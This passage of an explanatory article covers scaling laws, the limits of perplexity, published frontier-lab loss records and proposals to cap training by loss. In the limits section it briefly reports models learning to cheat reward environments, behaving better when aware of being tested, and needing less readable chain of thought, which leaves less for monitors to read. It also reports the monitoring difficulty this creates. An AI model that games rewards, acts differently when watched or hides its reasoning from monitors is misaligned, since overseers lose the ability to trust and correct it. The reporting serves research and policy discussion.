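−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph, for the third-easiest group, shows a close match. The other predictions did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

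This is a success, but only for a restricted kind of task. OpenAI could fit the formula only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts. That rule excludes any ability that the small models lacked completely, the case that worried Wei and colleagues. The average logarithm also differs from the usual score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

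OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave as an example a task on which its earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

### Predicting an average score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tried something similar in the open. They trained 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their method has three steps:

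1. Fit a formula that gives the loss from the training compute and the number of tokens per parameter.
2. Fit a second formula that gives the average error rate on a set of tasks from the loss L: error = ε − k × e^(−γL), where ε, k and γ are constants.
3. For a planned model, use the first formula to predict the loss and the second to turn it into an error rate.

Perplexity is e^L, so the second formula makes the error rate a power law in perplexity, where ε is the error rate of a very bad model.

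The researchers predicted the average error on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, using models that together took about a twentieth of its compute. The table gives the size of each mistake as a percentage of the true error rate. (HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a described event.)

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
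|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

Loss predicts average performance across tasks very well, but it predicts performance on most individual tasks poorly. Averaging smooths out irregularities in individual tasks, such as a sudden rise in performance or noise from a small test set.

The 0.05% error was probably partly due to luck. The same method was off by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. When the researchers left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit, the error for the RedPajama average grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predicting the loss took far less compute. The researchers predicted the loss of the 900-billion-token run to within 0.7% from models that used a three-hundredth of the compute.

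Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the method. They started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. They report that adding harder tasks such as MMLU doesn't overturn the result, but their main test, like OpenAI's, covers abilities that small models already have.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks and plotted each one against loss. They sorted the plots into six kinds:

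| Kind | How performance changes as loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises and stays close to a trend |
| Noisy | It rises but scatters widely |
| Breakthrough | It is flat, then rises abruptly and levels off |
| Nonmonotonic | It goes up and down |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Trendless | It is flat or too noisy to read |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The researchers sorted the plots by eye, without numerical cut-offs, so another team might get a somewhat different percentage. They could also see the largest models' results as they sorted. Forecasting those results from the small models alone is harder than recognising that a complete curve is smooth, so the share of tasks that a developer could forecast may be even lower.

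However, these models are small by current standards, and a task can look trendless because the models tested are too alike. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group of models, whose losses covered a narrow range, but a clearer one in Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses varied more. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in the second group. The two teams had used different prompts and a different number of answer choices, among other things, so a curve measured with one version of a test may not hold for another.

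The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. When loss was measured on C4 text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve for HellaSwag. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than expected from their loss. C4 consists of English web text, so these models probably predict code badly, but predicting code has little to do with HellaSwag's everyday situations described in English. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better at a given loss.

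### What the training text adds to N and D

If the training text changes the relation between loss and scores, then information about the text should help to predict scores. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tested this on 92 open decoders released between 2019 and 2024. They recorded each model's parameters, training tokens, design and mix of text, then trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores from these features. The table gives the average mistake in percentage points, on models held out of the fit:

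| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | N and D only | With other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% compared with using N and D alone. On MMLU, most of the reduction still came from scale, with N and D cutting the average error by 8.3 points and the other features by 0.4. The mix of text matters more for LAMBADA.

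The share of computer code in the training data was among the most useful features. Models trained on more code did better on HumanEval, but those trained on more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do worse on language tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% as a compromise. Architectural choices unrelated to size had small effects.

These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, and developers who use a lot of code may have other practices in common. Many developers had not published their mix of training text, so the researchers made a rough estimate of it by classifying passages the models generated without a prompt. To check the main findings, they trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes, and the results largely agreed, though each run used only 10 billion tokens. The statistical model can't extrapolate to models larger than those it was fitted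 to, so it is more useful for choosing a mix of text than for forecasting a frontier model's performance.

### Perplexity as a guide for choosing between models

Developers often pick the model with the lowest perplexity when they have no better test. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, uses a proof and experiments to show how this can go wrong.

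The proof covers decoders that copy strings of zeros and ones, with any common position encoding, and always output their most probable token. Suppose such a model can copy every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). If γ is zero, so that the model gives each correct bit of the infinite string a probability of 1, its log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero as they get longer.

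A model can copy a very long input incorrectly and still have a low average loss, because changing one bit of the input hardly changes what the model computes. For example, if one bit is flipped in a 1,000-bit string that the model copies well, the model still outputs the original string, so it gets 999 bits right and one wrong. If it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 at those 999 positions and 0.001 at the flipped one, its average loss is only 0.008. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small model that they trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

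Their second argument doesn't depend on length. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. With accuracy a and confidence 1 − γ, its loss is

−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each confident mistake has a loss of 4.6. The second model is more accurate, but a developer choosing by perplexity would reject it. At the same confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model's loss.

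To find out when this happens in practice, the researchers trained a model to judge whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with lower perplexity tended to perform better (a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and performance). On strings of 128 bits, copies with higher perplexity tended to perform better, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

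The claim is that perplexity can rank models wrongly, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The proof shows that misleading strings exist but not how common they are, and the ranking experiment used only one artificial task. A high loss for confident mistakes is also desirable when someone relies on the model's probabilities, as a doctor weighing a diagnosis might. None of this contradicts the findings of Du and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same text.

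In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research in assuming that models with equal perplexity have equal abilities if their pretraining data is the same, even when their size or architecture differs. Their own experiments show that a small study can easily get the loss wrong. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law after trying 4 training settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated, so they recommend small runs more for comparing designs than for forecasting exact numbers.

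Within one recipe, a developer can use loss to choose between designs and to forecast average performance across many tasks. Forecasts for a single task are much less reliable, particularly if the small models still perform at chance. Comparing losses across recipes is even riskier. This includes comparisons between masked diffusion and autoregressive models, where the compute gap was much smaller when measured by test accuracy than by loss.

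## Loss records published by frontier laboratories

Companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models, because the figures would show competitors how well their pretraining is going. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Their records cover much more capable models than any of the controlled experiments do. But these models are finished products that differ in many ways, and the records plot loss against date rather than training compute, which Raschka would have preferred.

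### OpenAI's series

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an internal model that OpenAI had not released. All the losses are for the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI had already used private text of this kind to evaluate GPT-4.5. Models trained on the web have often seen public test questions or close variants of them, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs.

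Some of the values below come from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40.5% |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 41.6% |
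| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 46.7% |
| Internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48.1% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. It rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the difference compounds with each token. For a typical 100-token stretch of this code, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the correct text about nine billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

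Most of the improvement came at the two ends of the series. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, which is right for 2026, but the released models came close to a plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI did reach a lower loss during those years with GPT-4.5, a larger model, so the near-plateau may partly reflect a choice to release smaller models that are cheaper to run.

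According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though nobody knows what these will be. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The link with mathematics was observed afterwards in a single series of models, which also received better post-training as their loss fell.

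Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss, according to Pachocki. The series therefore measures only pretraining.

### The break in early 2026

Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted a line with a single bend to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times.

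How soon OpenAI's released models go from 0.761 to 0.70 depends on whether the new rate lasts. They would take less than five months at 0.156 a year and almost three years at 0.022 a year.

The ratio of seven is large partly because the earlier slope was shallow. The first segment combines a drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no change, so a straight line fits it poorly. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, and the rate since February is nearly three times that.

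This fits an explanation from gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. gw cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who gave a similar description of Spud, the codename for a model finished around March 2026. If so, the slope is steep because delayed gains arrived together, and it should ease once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

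The internal model's loss doesn't yet show whether the trend is slowing. It is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the new rate, and a company's best internal model could easily be that far ahead of its latest release either way. METR left the internal model out of the fit.

### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per old token would equal about 0.96 per new token (0.91/0.95), and GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected change like this would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later speed-up. It could not cause the fall in loss after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed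 the tokenizer again.

OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. This affects comparisons between models less than absolute loss values, since an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. Comparisons are less reliable if the newer models happen to be especially good at the kind of code in the set.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. To check whether the choice of text matters, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly depended on which one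 he used.

That reduces Ord's worry but doesn't remove it. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker than those between the three collections, and one company's codebase is more like an individual dataset than a collection. OpenAI could answer most of the question by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

The irreducible loss on this code is also unknown. GPT-4 and the internal model differ by 0.178, which is 20% of GPT-4's reducible loss if the irreducible loss is zero, 35% if it is 0.4, and 85% if it is 0.7. In the last case no model could reach 0.68, so Pachocki's expectation assumes a lower irreducible loss. A straight-line trend in the losses must also flatten eventually, and the chart does not show when.

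### Anthropic's series

Anthropic's reply came from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also the first author of the 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own losses, measured on Anthropic's own code. 机器之心 gives the values, together with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. (机器之心 places the release of Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, so the table gives the later month.)

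| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
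| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third the size of OpenAI's, but the two companies measure loss on different code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much better Anthropic's models are. On AECI, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, only 3 points below Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

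Kaplan says that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes may not be, because a drop of 0.01 in loss need not mean the same thing on two different test sets. It is safer to compare each company's losses with its own earlier ones.

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The released models in the table don't show much of a turn. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year, and from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 by about 0.022 a year. The steepening appears mainly if the last point is the internal model from November, which gives about 0.043 a year. That comparison flatters recent progress, because it sets a model that Anthropic hasn't released yet against older models dated by their release. (Starting before Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger family of models than its predecessors, would also make the slope for 2026 steeper.)

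So Anthropic's pretraining may have sped up by a factor of about two, and OpenAI's by about seven. If an advance available to the whole industry had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's would probably have been closer in size. The difference favours gw's explanation that OpenAI was recovering from a problem of its own.

### The part that loss leaves out

The three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 have the same loss, but the last scores more than 10 points higher than the first. Scores rose by that much in eight months, a rate of nearly 16 points a year, with no measurable improvement in pretraining. The same thing happened at OpenAI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but score 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The reasoning model o1 scored 142.5 with the same loss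 as GPT-4o.

If these models share a base model, their losses are equal because each product is a differently post-trained version of the same pretrained network. The comparison would then be close to a controlled experiment on post-training, and would show that post-training has a large effect.

GPT-4.5 is harder to fit into a ranking by loss. It has a lower loss on code than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower on the index, at 137. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss got about equal scores, but they compared base models trained with one recipe. GPT-4.5 and o3 are not base models, and their training recipes differ.

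Among the Claude models of mid to late 2026, though, loss tracks capability very well. The seven models from Fable 5 onwards rank in the same order by loss as by AECI, except that the internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower AECI. These models came out within about five months of one another, so their post-training was probably similar. Loss seems to be a good guide to capability as long as post-training stays much the same, and a poor one when it changes.

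Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions in open models. He took reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted an equation of the form

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss.

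The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but later models tend to have lower losses, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effects of date and loss. The estimated effect of date is also well below the 16 points a year that the Sonnets gained at constant loss. This may be because the Sonnets got a large one-time gain from being taught to reason at length, whereas Ivanov's models could all reason already.

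### Capability indices and time horizons

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the public version of the index, the ECI. Scores on it began rising faster in 2024, well before OpenAI's losses began falling faster. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, it estimated that the highest score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

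METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards, which means about tenfold growth each year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's analysis of the same benchmark found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024. Both analyses find an acceleration at roughly the same time, but its size depends on the method and on which models are included.

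Epoch AI also looked at WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, without the break seen on some other tests. One possible reason is that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

Improvements in loss and capability accelerated at different times. In 2024 the capability indices accelerated while OpenAI's losses were almost flat. In 2026 OpenAI's losses fell sharply, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. METR takes this to mean that the conversion between loss and capability is not stable.

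The units may explain some of this. A one-point gain in ECI doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. So even if two measures follow the same underlying progress, a seven-fold change in the slope of one need not appear as a seven-fold change in the other.

The industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores followed their old trend until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made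 a year earlier, especially since nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and suggests a mixture: a jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, a jump, a bend and a combination of the two all fit reasonably well. Outsiders can do little better, because Anthropic has kept most of the relevant data private.

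### Limits tied to loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field could agree to common limits. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who considers perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

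机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do when models start to answer everything correctly. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A laboratory can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some dangerous behaviour may arise.

The second reason has become more important. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

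Kaplan thinks loss would make a bad limit, though he agrees with much of this. He calls loss an excellent research tool and considers it a better guide to capability than training compute. He also shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

A limit on loss alone would not work. Set at a loss of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. However, Pachocki's proposal also mentions other measurements, and a second limit on capability after post-training would have stopped o3.

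Ivanov's estimate also suggests that, even with this gap, freezing loss would cut the pace of progress by about half if his result carries over to the largest laboratories. He stresses that it may well not carry over, and that half is the most a limit on loss could achieve. A laboratory that could no longer improve its pretraining would move its researchers and computers to post-training, where progress would presumably speed up.

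Kaplan next objects that a laboratory could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. It could also train with a different objective, such as text diffusion. Masked diffusion models, for example, trailed autoregressive models by much more in loss than in test accuracy.

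A laboratory could raise its model's loss with a simple change to training. Suppose it trained the model to reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token. Every correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss would rise by −log 0.9, or 0.105. This would raise the loss of OpenAI's internal model from 0.732 to 0.837, well above that of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a little post-training could undo the change. In a more extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise.

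An evaluator with access to the model would notice either trick, but it would be harder to prove that an unusual learning-rate schedule was a trick. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company loses no sales by inflating it. A company that wanted to lower its score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

Kaplan's most interesting objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models more dangerous, because laboratories would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for success. A badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to cheat for higher scores, and Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

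He cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together as evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

This evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison doesn't address the main claim either. To do that, Anthropic would have to compare the behaviour of two equally capable models, one built from a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning and the other from a large base model with little.

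OpenAI has a good counterargument. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer. This leaves less for monitors to read, and much of today's monitoring depends on reading the chain of thought. Kaplan concedes the point and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He answers that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. Neither company has published measurements that show whether monitors improve as much as the models they monitor.

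Lorica points out another difficulty with any pause in pretraining. A laboratory waiting at a limit can spend the time looking for better training methods, so when the limit rises, its next model may improve by more than it would have without the pause.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports waiting some days after training a new internal model before using it for research on capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

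A set of measures like this is harder to game than a single number, but it would also be harder for outsiders to check. For example, AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it. By contrast, anyone can compare a published loss with an agreed limit, provided that an independent evaluator has confirmed the measurement.

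## Tests of whether worrying capabilities grow with scale

Concern about scaling language models first reached a wide public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI called withholding the full model an experiment. It released a 117-million-parameter version immediately and larger ones in stages, to give people time to study each.

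Reactions to the delayed release of GPT-2 were mixed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic response as largely negative, with many researchers suspecting a bid for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF criticised alarmist coverage and noted that OpenAI had given a few journalists early access to the full model. Howard estimated that anyone could build a similar model for about $100,000, which a government planning a disinformation campaign could afford but many people who might build defences could not. But the delay also gave everyone time to prepare, and Howard did not take a side. Six months later, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

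In a small study during GPT-2's staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model in November 2019.

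OpenAI published a detector with the full GPT-2 model. The detector, built from the masked model RoBERTa, caught about 95% of the full model's texts, which OpenAI did not consider good enough for using it alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and GPT-2 had written one text in 100, only about one in six flagged texts would be GPT-2's.

GPT-3's developers tested misuse more directly in 2020. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had models of eight sizes each write an article of about 200 words to go with each one. Around 80 people per model then tried to tell the generated articles from the real ones.

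| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86 |
| 125 million parameters | 76 |
| 350 million | 61 |
| 760 million | 68 |
| 1.3 billion | 62 |
| 2.7 billion | 62 |
| 6.7 billion | 60 |
| 13 billion | 55 |
| 175 billion | 52 |

Readers' accuracy at spotting the largest model's articles was still 52% when the articles were about 500 words long, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measured whether the articles looked real, which is only part of what a propagandist needs, and readers had no way to check the facts. But all eight models were trained on the same text, so the fall in accuracy as the models got larger is good evidence that size made the writing harder to spot.

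BERT-type models caused less alarm of this kind because they are poor at writing text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known criticism that covers them, is mainly about the money and energy used in training and the biases that models absorb from web text. Bias matters in BERT-type models because people use them to rank and classify, for instance in search engines.

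### Abilities and tendencies

Studies of risk measure both dangerous abilities, which are harmful things a model can do when asked, such as writing propaganda, and harmful tendencies, which are harmful things it does unprompted, such as repeating a superstition to a user who wanted a fact. Abilities are likely to grow as models become generally more capable. Tendencies depend more on which outputs the training text makes likely and which ones post-training rewards, so they could improve or worsen in a larger model.

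### Memorised text

Memorisation has the clearest relationship with size. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave four GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when generating the most probable token at each step. Between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points, a trend that fitted the results almost perfectly.

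Larger models are also better at predicting text outside their training data, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so it had memorised most of what it reproduced.

The 19-point figure comes from a sample chosen to include many passages repeated in the training data, so it overstates memorisation of ordinary text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 2 trillion parameters.

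Data preparation can matter more than size. Meta trained its OPT models on a collection that overlapped with GPT-Neo's but had duplicates removed. Larger OPT models also reproduced more of GPT-Neo's training text, but at far lower rates, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced less of it than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Removing duplicates may explain only part of this difference, because OPT had not trained on all of that text.

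Among newer models, larger ones still memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could reproduce more passages from books than smaller versions could, and was more likely to reproduce the passages that those versions had also memorised. The link is dependable enough that *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a model's size from how well it predicts famous texts.

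Memorisation is also the one risk for which researchers have compared masked and autoregressive models at several sizes. Carlini and colleagues tested T5 by hiding 15% of a passage and checking whether the model restored it perfectly. Larger T5 models did so more often, but the 3-billion-parameter version restored only 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times in the training text, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The two models were trained on different text and tested differently, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the objective itself.

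In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model, both with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same settings. They then trained both models for one pass over emails from the energy company Enron and tried to extract the email addresses, prompting with the 100 tokens before each one. They counted an address as extractable if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it at least once, which requires a chance of only about 1 in 14,000 per attempt.

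| Model | Way of generating | Addresses extracted, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion | One token at a time | 213 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion | All tokens at once | 0 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion | One token at a time | 16 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | All tokens at once | 9 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | One token at a time | 179 |

Extraction also rose with size among the smaller diffusion models. The masked models may look safer partly because masked diffusion needs many times more compute to reach the same loss, so the 1.1-billion-parameter model had probably learned less of everything. The test also suits autoregressive models, which are trained to complete a text from its beginning. Comparing models at equal loss, with gaps in the middle of the text as well as at the end, would better show whether masking protects privacy.

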